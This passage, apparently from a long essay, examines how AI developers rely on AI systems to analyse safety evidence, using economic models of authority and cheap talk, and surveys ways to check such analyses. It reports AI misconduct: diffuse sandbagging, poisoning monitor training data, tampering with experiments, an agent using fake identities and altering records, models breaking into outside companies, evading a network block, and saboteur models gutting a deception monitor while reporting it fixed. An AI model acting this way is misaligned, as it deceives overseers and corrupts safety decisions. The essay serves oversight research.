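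He is fairly confident that something like this exists. He gives AI systems that start well inside it a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month of lead over other dangers, though he puts a question mark after that figure, and it assumes the handover went well. He admits that nobody knows how good the first systems must be. His rough target is AI as capable and sensible as the best human safety researchers. He would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

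The basin is a reason for hope about the long run, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust a particular analysis today. As Greenblatt says, people also can't easily check the results of work to improve a successor's alignment. If Opus 4.7's summaries had missed a serious flaw in Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 might have corrected the flaw in its own successor, or it might have treated it as normal.

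### The alternative

Even an AI analysis of doubtful reliability can be the best one available. Greenblatt expects avoiding deference to become increasingly impractical as AI improves, partly because checking takes so long. When a project depends on messy conceptual reasoning, people could need many months or even years to review several years' worth of AI work. He thinks that if a developer is in a great hurry and can't get more time, its best strategy is probably to defer fully to AI systems that are just capable enough for the job.

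He also says a rushed handover would be hugely risky and more time would be far better. People who quote only his conclusion about the rushed case leave this out.

The condition matters because the alternative to trusting the AI depends on the deadline. Suppose an AI system would wrongly clear an unsafe model 10% of the time, staff working to the same deadline 20% of the time, and staff with three extra months 5% of the time. In this invented example, deferring to the AI is safer only if the extra three months aren't available. The developer has a commercial reason to conclude that they aren't, and Greenblatt worries about a bias toward building more capable AI, with safety as a possible excuse.

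Doing as well as people is also a low standard for a dangerous decision. Clymer and colleagues ask for advisers whose judgements are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers. If people are bad at recognising a scheming model, an AI system could meet that standard and still be bad at it. Some people take the wide disagreement among safety researchers about what to do as evidence that AI advisers couldn't get it right either. Greenblatt replies that human researchers would face the same problem, so the disagreement isn't a reason to prefer them. But he accepts that it could be a reason to think the risk is high whoever does the work.

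Whether trust is reasonable also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In most fields, later research or experience exposes bad results, and people correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. For a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the usual process still works reasonably well, and a developer can learn from misplaced trust. Deference is therefore easier to defend for weaker models, provided the developer has established that they are weaker by some means other than the same unchecked analysis.

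The four premises therefore support some uses of AI analysis much better than others. They support it fairly well when a Claude model summarises which bad behaviours are common in a training run, because people can check samples of the summaries, the model has little obvious reason to hide common behaviours, and staff couldn't read nearly as much in the same time. They give little support for trusting an AI's analysis of whether a new model has a hidden goal, because no system has a record of answering that question correctly. If the analysing system is closely related to the assessed model, its honesty is also in doubt for the same reasons as the assessed model's.

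People may be no better than an AI at judging whether a model has a hidden goal, so the AI's analysis can still be the better one. But when both answers are poor, a developer can leave the question open and choose safeguards that would work even if the model did have a hidden goal. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it promised, in the card for Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The report for Opus 4.6 had to cover both the model and the company's safeguards, which people can inspect more easily than a model's goals.

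## How dependence gives power to the system and to those who run it

A developer that acts on an analysis nobody can check loses some control over its own decision. The AI system or the people who run it may gain that control, but sometimes nobody does, as when a driver follows a bad map.

*Power* here means the ability to change people's decisions to suit an aim. People who rely on a faulty thermometer to choose their clothes may go out without a coat. The thermometer influences their decision but has no power over them, because it can't vary its reading to make them dress a certain way. A landlord who sets a tenant's thermometer to read high, hoping for fewer complaints about the heating, does have power over the tenant.

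An AI system that analyses safety data may have no aim, like a thermometer, or have one, like a landlord. Here, a system has an aim if it adjusts its reports in ways that steer decisions towards a particular result, whether or not it consciously wants that result. A system with no such aim can mislead people but has no power over them. Its operators may still have power, because they write its prompts, control its training and access, and choose what happens to its output.

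Dependence gives power to the system or those who run it only if they can choose what to report. One way to judge how much choice they have is to compare the most reassuring and the most alarming reports that the decision-maker would accept without objecting. If both would lead to the same decision, choosing between them gives nobody any power. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol were far apart, but METR based its conclusions on other evidence, so choosing a different figure probably wouldn't have changed them.

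When an AI system summarises more transcripts than anyone can read, people can check an incident it reports but not its claim that there were no others. Hiding a problem is therefore easier than inventing one, so an unverifiable summary mostly gives the system and those who run it the power to make a model look safe.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary companies, where managers often approve proposals they know little about. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have formal authority over a release, but whether they also have real authority depends on what they know.

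In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for the boss. The subordinate learns which is which with probability *e*, and the boss learns it through her own efforts with probability *E*. If she knows, she picks her favourite. If only he knows, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

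*e* × (1 − *E*).

Suppose an AI adviser takes the subordinate's place and finds the answer 90% of the time. If the boss also finds it 90% of the time on her own, the adviser has real authority in 9% of decisions. If her chance of finding it falls to 20%, the adviser has real authority in 72%. The increase comes entirely from the boss no longer keeping up, since the adviser's ability and the company's rules are the same in both cases.

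The cost to her depends on how well the adviser's favourite project suits her. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence. They measure it by α, the share of her best possible payoff that she can expect when the adviser's favourite goes ahead. If her best payoff is 1, she can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α, before subtracting the cost of learning. With *e* at 0.9, this gives:

| Boss's chance of knowing (*E*) | Adviser has real authority | Boss's payoff if α = 1 | Boss's payoff if α = 0.5 |
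|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 0.92 | 0.56 |

A boss loses little by knowing less than an adviser who shares the boss's interests. Likewise, a company would lose little by leaving real authority with an AI system if the system's aims matched its own. But the company can't assume this match in an alignment assessment, because the assessment is supposed to test for it.

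Congruence also affects how hard the boss tries to learn. By informing herself, she gains 1 − α*e*. With α at 0.8, this gain falls from 0.60 to 0.28 as *e*, the adviser's success rate, rises from 50% to 90%. She rationally checks less as the adviser improves, which further increases the adviser's real authority. If she has overestimated α, she will check too little and be less likely to discover her mistake.

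Overwork and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners on a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An executive who first sees the evidence in a near-final report is in a similar position.

The subordinate may also prefer to keep the boss uninformed. In the model, he volunteers information that would help her investigate only if he expects her preferred project to give him more than a fraction *e* of his best possible payoff, where *e* is the probability that he finds the answer himself. An adviser that finds the answer 90% of the time would volunteer such information only if it expected the boss's preferred project to give it more than 90% of its best payoff. A capable adviser whose aims differ even moderately from the boss's therefore does better by sharing less of this information.

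But the boss doesn't always have to approve what she can't assess. As Aghion and Tirole point out, the result depends on her liking the option the adviser prefers at least as much as doing nothing. A disastrous release is much worse than no release. If the adviser has *hard* information, which she can verify once she sees it, she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser shows her evidence that rules out the harmful option. She can't do this with an unverifiable analysis, which is *soft* information. She has to weigh the benefits of release against a danger she can't assess, and may do better to refuse.

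### When the adviser can say anything

Many safety decisions are about degree, such as how strict safeguards should be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed adviser who sends a message to someone whose decision affects them both. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because the adviser can say anything without penalty and the decision-maker can't verify it.

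Suppose the risk from a model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows the true figure. The decision-maker wants the level of precautions to equal the risk, while the adviser wants it 0.1 lower. Both know this, and the harm to each grows with the square of the gap between the actual level and the one they want.

Exact, honest reports can't last in this situation. If the decision-maker believed them, the adviser would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.4. Knowing this, she would add 0.1 to every report, so the adviser would subtract 0.2, and so on. But the adviser can credibly say something vaguer, such as whether the risk is in a lower or higher range. The decision-maker then sets precautions to match the average risk in that range.

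If the ranges meet at *t*, she chooses *t*/2 for the lower one and (1 + *t*)/2 for the higher. An adviser who sees a risk of exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would have a reason to lie about risks close to *t*. Its preferred level, *t* − 0.1, must therefore be halfway between her two responses:

*t* − 0.1 = *t*/2 + 1/4, so *t* = 0.7.

She acts as if the risk were either 0.35 or 0.85. Risks of 0.02 and 0.69 lead to the same precautions, even though the adviser can tell them apart and would have been better off under a system in which she could believe what it said.

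This is the most informative outcome possible with a bias of 0.1. In his lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the limits for this version of the model. Three distinct messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the adviser can convey nothing, and the decision-maker does best to ignore the adviser.

She might do better to let the adviser decide. Without advice, she would set precautions at 0.5 and typically miss the right level by 0.29 (the root-mean-square error). With the two messages, she would miss by about 0.18. If the adviser decided, the error would be no more than 0.1. A company that believes its AI system has only a small bias therefore has a reason to give the system formal authority as well. But if the bias were actually 0.4, letting the adviser decide would usually be worse than ignoring it.

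If an adviser prefers release to no release whatever the risk, its recommendation on whether to release carries no information, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in his lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. Its comparisons can still be informative. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants a sale can credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a system that favoured release might be believable about which of two snapshots is safer, though Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are.

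The adviser in the precautions example doesn't lower the average precaution. It stays at 0.5, the same as the average risk, because the decision-maker knows about the bias and allows for it. She loses information, and the adviser also ends up further from what it wants. If she wrongly believed that the adviser was unbiased, she would accept the exact figures it reported and set nearly every precaution 0.1 too low, so the adviser would control the outcome. This second case is more worrying because people don't know the size or direction of any bias in AI systems.

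### How well the models fit AI systems

Both models were designed for people with settled interests, and they fit operators better than AI systems. The system doing the analysis may have no aim, in which case its reports can be wrong without giving it any power. Or it may be biased towards reports that readers approve of, but this bias doesn't always favour release.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, advisers can withhold information but can't lie. A system that must cite a transcript for each finding is close to that other end, because people can check the transcripts and catch it lying. Honesty training presumably moves a system in the same direction, but nobody knows how well this works for claims that no trainer could check.

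Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in a poorly informed boss. Her subordinate expects her to overrule him less often, so he works harder to find good projects. This argument is much weaker for an AI system, which has no obvious reason to work less hard because someone may overrule it. The developer therefore loses control without getting extra effort in return.

The boss in the model also knows whether she is informed, but an executive who has read a clear, detailed AI summary may feel informed even though everything she knows came from the system. Asking the same system to explain the evidence would make her more confident without raising *E*, her chance of knowing the answer independently.

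### What a system could change

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) examines how Claude Mythos Preview might misuse its position inside the company. The update considers models that exploit or tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make later disasters more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. It includes unintended harm from a model's misbehaviour, but excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

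The most direct route to power is through release decisions. Anthropic imagines a model tampering with a small number of experiments to reverse their results. Anyone who saw the tampering would recognise it as misconduct, but it could be rare enough to miss. The model might also persuade staff that a suspicious result was normal.

Anthropic thinks its monitoring protects moderately well. Catching even a small percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then look for others. This argument is reasonable for code, where tampering leaves a record, but Anthropic expects monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. Release decisions rely most directly on the interpretation of results, which a model can slant without changing any data.

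A system could also affect *safeguards*, by making a danger look too small to need them or by working on them badly. Anthropic describes "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would write buggy code, report fake data or pursue unpromising ideas slightly more often than its ability would explain. Each act would be simple and look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic thinks that when a project is the main priority of at least one employee, such sandbagging is unlikely to lead to fundamentally wrong conclusions or to more than quadruple the time needed to get an experiment or safeguard right.

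That still leaves room for considerable harm. If a safeguard should take three weeks, a fourfold delay means it takes twelve. At the pace of Anthropic's releases this summer, the company would have put out at least one more model during the extra nine weeks.

Models can also affect the training of their successors. Anthropic staff use Mythos Preview to generate data, and the company considers whether the model could poison the data used to train later models. To give a successor a consistent hidden aim, Mythos Preview would have to insert enough bad data to have an effect while keeping each example subtle and the total amount of visibly suspicious data small. Anthropic expects this to be difficult. Poisoning the data for a future automated monitor would be easier, partly because the company usually reviews such data less strictly, and a poisoned monitor could miss problems in every model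 it checked.

Finally, a system can affect which questions people ask. Anthropic wanted to know whether any of Mythos Preview's training environments rewarded seeking power, so it had an early version of the same model rate each one out of 100. None scored above 18. People reviewed every environment that scored above 5 and the 0.3% that the model failed to rate, and found nothing concerning.

People checked the ratings that looked worst, but the model determined which those were. If it had wrongly given an environment a 3, this review would probably have missed the error. There is no sign that the model rated anything dishonestly, and Anthropic says the result matched what staff already understood about the environments. But a system in this position could mislead people by directing their attention elsewhere, without falsifying anything they were going to read.

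Anthropic rates each of its defences against these dangers as weak or moderate, and the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. One of the defences is that staff don't yet trust Claude very much. In April, the company said that no critical part of its research and development relied on Claude without human review or other checks for mistakes. It expects this to change as models become more reliable, which would weaken the defence.

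The defence already looked weaker for safety assessments by May, when Anthropic relied on Claude's summaries of Opus 4.8 training transcripts that people mostly hadn't read.

### The people who run the analysis

Operators have more obvious aims than AI systems do. They may want to meet a deadline, protect a product or prove a rival team wrong. If they run the monitoring, they don't need to evade it.

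The team that runs an automated assessment chooses the scenarios, writes the judge model's instructions and decides which findings go in the summary. Each choice may be defensible, but a team that badly wanted to secure or block a release could make every choice favor that outcome without falsifying anything, and executives would see only the results.

Teams could also slant their reports before they used AI, but when dozens of people read the transcripts, many knew enough about the evidence to object to a misleading summary. If an AI system does the reading, only a few people may know how it was set up, so anyone who wants to slant the report needs fewer colleagues to go along with it.

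AI can also help executives check the team. A chief executive who can question a model about the original data needs to rely less on the team's account. Anthropic has a partial version of this check, in which Claude compares a draft with internal messages. Such checks are much less useful if the same team writes the prompt and decides what the model can read.

Boards are in a weaker position, especially when they learn of a decision afterwards, as Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally do. Aghion and Tirole find that superiors have less reason to intervene when they share the benefits with others. If one director spends a week studying a Risk Report, all the directors benefit, so each may sensibly hope that someone else will do the reading.

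Regulators and the public usually know far less about a model than the developer's executives do. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that developers evaluate the safety of their own models and decide which failures matter and what the public should know. They want licensed outside organisations to verify developers' claims.

Freedman and Hadfield's main examples are the security incidents that came to light in July. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. They argue that the public knows about these failures only because the developers chose to disclose them. Their argument is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed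 suspicious activity itself.

Publishing more results doesn't necessarily reduce a developer's power. In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results from tests of dangerous capabilities without explaining why those results meant the models were safe enough. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind gave scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds for individual tests meant.

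The scores also depended on choices that few outsiders could assess. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability, a model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed for several attempts at each task instead of one.

Outsiders can sometimes check a published score by repeating the test, but the developer's judgment that the score means the system is "safe enough" is harder to check. If the developer hasn't said beforehand which results would count as dangerous, it can reach the same conclusion whatever the score. Anthropic was more open about the limits of its AI research tests for Opus 4.6, but it turned instead to a staff survey, which is even harder for outsiders to check.

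AI could make it easier for a developer to appear to answer this criticism, because a model can quickly write a plausible explanation of how any set of results supports a conclusion the developer has already reached. Readers would then need to know whether the developer settled on its reasoning before or after seeing the results.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways advanced AI could help a few people seize control of a state: leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them, someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

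Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders they consider illegal or wrong. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could remove this check. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Managers could later tell the system to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, which human engineers might refuse to do or might report to someone.

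A secretly loyal model would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive at a leading AI developer. If the company used the model to assess new models, it could approve others with the same loyalty. Davidson and colleagues compare secret loyalty to scheming, except that scheming would arise by accident and someone would create a secret loyalty on purpose. Because the two are similar, tests for hidden goals might detect both. But an executive who had planted a secret loyalty might also control the tests, which is much less likely to be a problem with scheming.

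Exclusive access could give a group power even without a disloyal model. If only its members could use a system able to analyse the newest models, everyone else would have to accept their analysis or do without. A mild form of this is already normal. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before giving a few customers access, so most outsiders who wanted to check the company's analyses had to use other models.

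The coup scenarios are still speculative. All three dangers depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, and an AI's loyalty, whether open or secret, would matter mainly once governments and armed forces relied on AI. Davidson and colleagues also thought it would then be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because this would take so much technical work. That protection will weaken if AI systems do more of the work with fewer people involved.

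### How much power this is in practice

Staff can refuse an AI system's advice, which considerably limits the system's power. No analysis could have persuaded Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was unable to write code, because too many employees had used it. A misleading analysis is most likely to change a close decision, such as whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold.

The right to refuse an AI system's advice is only formal authority, because people who can't tell good advice from bad have no particular reason to reject the bad advice. They can still refuse to release any model until someone gives them evidence they can check. This works even when they know little, but it delays releases, and companies under competitive pressure may not accept that often.

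Developers can also consult several systems, and in theory competition between them can produce honest advice. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers know the same facts and the decision-maker has an option that both dislike. If she threatens to choose it whenever they disagree, neither can do better than tell the truth. A developer could try this by delaying a release whenever two systems disagreed about its safety, provided that both systems leaned towards release.

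This depends on the advisers seeing exactly the same facts. Lu (2017) studied several biased advisers whose behaviour had to still make sense if they might observe the facts slightly differently. These advisers conveyed only part of what they knew, as a single adviser would, and consulting advisers with small and opposite biases worked best. Two Claude models are unlikely to have opposite biases. A rival company's model might be better, since its operators could gain from a harsh verdict, but both companies also have an interest in the public believing that AI is safe.

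The strongest reason to doubt an AI system's power is that public reports don't appear to include a case in which a system distorted an analysis and thereby changed a developer's safety decision. The closest case found comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Gökmen (2026) describes in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*. An agent running on an Anthropic model sought approval to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. When someone challenged it, it altered earlier records.

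The institute called this the most severe unprompted deception of a real person that it had seen. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 cybersecurity tests, mostly with Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the testers had reduced the safeguards, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent tried to manipulate someone who could approve its code. This is similar to manipulating a release decision, but no developer's decision was at stake.

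OpenAI disclosed more incidents in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) counts six, in which internal models reportedly concealed errors, fabricated information and tried to bypass restrictions. A model that does these things could distort a safety analysis, but neither account links the behaviour to a changed release decision.

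The lack of a known case is some evidence that AI systems haven't used this kind of power much. Anthropic argues that researchers pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work and would notice if a model sandbagged often enough to do serious damage. This argument is fairly persuasive for frequent sabotage but weaker for a single well-chosen distortion, which could look like an honest mistake and might never be discovered.

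Developers' power is less hypothetical than the system's. They already decide which tests to run, what counts as passing and how much to publish, and they have an interest in releasing their models.

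## Checking the work again: reruns, samples, planted errors and second models

A developer that controls its own tests can still give staff a fair chance of catching a bad analysis. Staff need the material behind the analysis, and the developer has to save that material before anyone knows what the analysis will conclude.

### Records and reruns

A useful record includes the exact versions of the assessed model and the analysing system, the test code, every prompt, the raw transcripts and everything the analysing system wrote, including its working notes. The analysing system may add to the record but must not be able to change or delete existing entries. Someone outside the team that ran the analysis should control access. That person can also compute a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and keep the hashes somewhere else.

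This makes sense even for a system with no known tendency to tamper, because models sometimes get access that nobody intended. Anthropic reports that an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 changed a setting in git, the software that tracks versions of code. The change made a test harness run one of the model's commands with root permissions, which give full control of a machine. Anthropic doesn't describe this as an attempt to alter evidence, but a system with root permissions on the machine that stores the transcripts could rewrite them.

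An engineer who has a good record of the analysis can repeat it. Models' answers vary, so the second result only needs to fall within the expected range. Regrading saved transcripts is enough to check the scores, and takes much less work than repeating the sessions.

Fixed versions also keep comparisons fair. Between two system cards, Anthropic made the software behind one of its stealth tests more reliable, which slightly changed the set of tasks that counted towards each model's score. It therefore retested all the models on the new setup before comparing them, since a change in the software could otherwise have looked like a difference between models.

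A matching rerun is good evidence that the reported result wasn't a fluke or a fabrication, but it will repeat any flaw in the test. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported the model's scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, and stated in the system card that it had trained only on the public training set. In fact, the training data had drawn on both sets. Anthropic corrected the card and replaced the scores with results on puzzles it hadn't trained on. Rerunning the original test would have produced the same scores, and only a record of the training data could have shown why they might be too high.

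### Reading a random sample

People can also check an AI summary by reading some of the transcripts themselves. If they read *n* transcripts chosen at random and none shows a certain behaviour, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. The table assumes five minutes per transcript:

| Transcripts read, with no finding | Highest plausible rate | Chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of transcripts | Reading time |
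|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 83 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% | 833 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 2,500 hours |

Finding no bad transcripts in a sample of 1,000 is fairly reassuring about common behaviours, but a set of 300,000 could still contain about 900 bad ones. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of transcripts, a company would need more than 60 people reading for a full week.

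Rates that low matter in practice. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tried to get around a network block during evaluations in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was "getting into evasion territory" before it went ahead.

A model could also deliberately misbehave so rarely that a small test would miss it, yet still have many chances to do so in wide use. Anthropic tests for this ability by telling a model to do something harmless, such as naming a variable "foo", about 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts per setting, Opus 4.8 never did it unless the prompt supplied a random string or told the model to generate one. Even then, it did so less than 0.5% of the time. Current models therefore seem bad at this strategy, which slightly strengthens the case for relying on samples.

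The arithmetic holds only if readers recognise the behaviour when they see it. If they notice only half the cases, they need to read twice as many transcripts. If a model sabotages code in ways that look like ordinary bugs, readers may notice almost none.

### Choosing what to read

Reading the riskiest-looking transcripts first makes much better use of people's time. Suppose 30 of 300,000 transcripts show a serious behaviour, and a screen picks out 3,000 risky-looking transcripts that include 20 of the 30. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from the whole set would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one of the 30, but would almost certainly see several if the 1,000 were chosen at random from the screened 3,000.

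This fails if the analysing system chooses the risky sessions and classifies the behaviour as normal, because all 30 cases may then be among the other 297,000 transcripts. A system could also produce this result deliberately to hide the behaviour. In July, Anthropic published case studies of misconduct by frontier models from several developers, including falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

A team can protect itself by using several methods to choose which transcripts to read. It can read some that the AI scored as worrying and others that match simple rules written by people, such as every session in which the model asked for administrator rights or edited a test. It should also read a random sample of those the AI scored as fine. In the sandbagging check on Opus 4.8, a researcher read only the five of 780 transcripts that Mythos Preview had flagged. Reading a random 100 of the other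 775 would have taken about a day. If none had shown sandbagging, the rate among the unflagged transcripts would probably have been below 3%.

Neither the analysing system nor its operators should be able to predict or influence the random part. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem when they assigned volunteers to two groups in a laboratory trial. An independent statistician made the draw using numbers that a public randomness service, run by the US standards agency, published at times the researchers had registered beforehand. Outsiders can check such a draw, and nobody could have picked a convenient result. A developer could choose transcripts the same way if it first fixed the list to draw from.

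### Planted errors in papers and code

Sampling reveals little about how well the AI reviewer finds rare faults, because the sample may not contain any. A team can instead plant known faults in the material, hide the list from the reviewer and measure the share it finds, which is called its *recall*. If it finds 54 of 60 planted faults, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%.

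The team can then estimate how many faults the reviewer missed in the real material. If the reviewer also found 18 genuine faults, it probably missed about two more, with an interval of roughly one to five. The team should also include some clean copies, since a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

All this is valid only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones. Planting also takes work, because someone has to invent realistic faults and make sure none remain in the final report.

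*To Err Is Human* (2025) applied the method to an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system found 54 of 90 planted mistakes, a recall of 60%. In a separate set of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed that 263 were real. They could confirm these by reading what the system had flagged, but they needed the planted mistakes to estimate how many it had missed. If it found natural mistakes at the same rate, those 60 papers contained about 175 more.

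The largest recent comparison found that models differed widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly wrong number to a conclusion that contradicted the rest of the paper. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of their errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

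Detailed instructions raised Opus 4.7's result to 53.3%. Letting it run code as well raised its recall for numerical errors from 79% to 91%. Errors about what a cited paper had found were much harder to catch. In astrophysics, the researchers' own reviewer, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. For safety assessments, this is a good reason to make an AI reviewer open the transcript behind each claim rather than only judge whether the claim sounds right.

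A reviewer can also notice a fault and leave it out of its report. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best caught only 27%. The system had identified some of the missed errors in its review log but omitted them from the final review, so anyone who had kept the log could have recovered them.

Anthropic uses planted flaws to test its models' diligence. In one test, a small codebase contained a function that silently changed a value, so a model had to follow the code through several files to find the right answer. Opus 4.8 was always right, while Opus 4.7, which had summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts, was wrong 25% of the time. Tracing code is a different task from summarising, and Anthropic describes these tests as simple and short, but the result suggests those summaries needed more checking than experts could do in a hundred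 hours.

These studies mostly used errors with a clear location and a right answer. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out harder questions, such as whether a paper's findings matter, and warn that their planted errors may not match the mix in real papers. Safety assessments do contain many easily located errors, such as miscopied figures. But the most dangerous mistake may be a test that measures the wrong thing, and a reviewer that catches most wrong numbers may still miss it.

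### Planted flaws in models

Developers have no collection of naturally misaligned models to try their alignment tests on. The closest substitute is to train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether auditors who don't know what the flaw is can find it.

Early results were mixed. In one such exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues found that three of four human teams could identify a hidden objective, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another, Taylor and colleagues found that talking to models wasn't enough to identify those that were sandbagging. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

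Testing how much an auditor's success depends on how a flaw was planted takes more than a handful of models, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each of 14 behaviours into four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

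Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Even under this generous rule, the agent succeeded only 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%, and the agent did worse with most tools than without them.

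One reason was that the agent relied too much on its tools. When it could read summaries of automated audits, its success rate fell to 30.9%. In runs where it read them, it questioned the suspect model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. People who read an AI summary before looking at the evidence may well make the same mistake.

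These detection rates can't be applied directly to a real assessment. A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find than a flaw that emerged by itself. On the same assumptions as before about aligned models, if a company's tests exposed 58% of concealing models, a clean report would lower a 5% chance of concealment to about 2.3%. If they exposed only 22%, the chance would fall to about 4.1%.

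### What a human auditor added

A smaller study is more relevant to a developer about to release a model, because it tested a lighter version of Anthropic's actual procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. Two other versions had no such training. When someone asked one of the three saboteurs to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the functions that detected deception and reported that the monitor was fixed.

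An automated agent ran about 700 scenarios and produced around 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who also judges the results of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He got all five right and put the probability for each saboteur above 97%.

The AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It almost always described the sabotage correctly in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when combining them into an overall report. The other two saboteurs' average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models, which also behaved erratically. Bowman found them by reading transcripts with high scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

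This is the best evidence that a few hours of human reading can correct an AI analysis. It also shows a specific weakness of summarising summaries, the method Anthropic used to review the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But five models is a small sample, and random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. The sabotaging models also didn't try to hide what they were doing, and sometimes wrote openly about their goal in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues don't claim that the same audit would catch a model that sabotaged subtly or behaved well whenever it noticed a test.

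Researchers are still developing methods for that harder case. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how briefly training a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviours, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The method has worked in controlled settings so far, but it still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

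### Second opinions from other models

A second AI system can reread far more than people can, but it helps only if it finds faults that the first one misses. It should therefore work from the original transcripts rather than the first system's summary or verdict, and people should read the cases where the two systems disagree.

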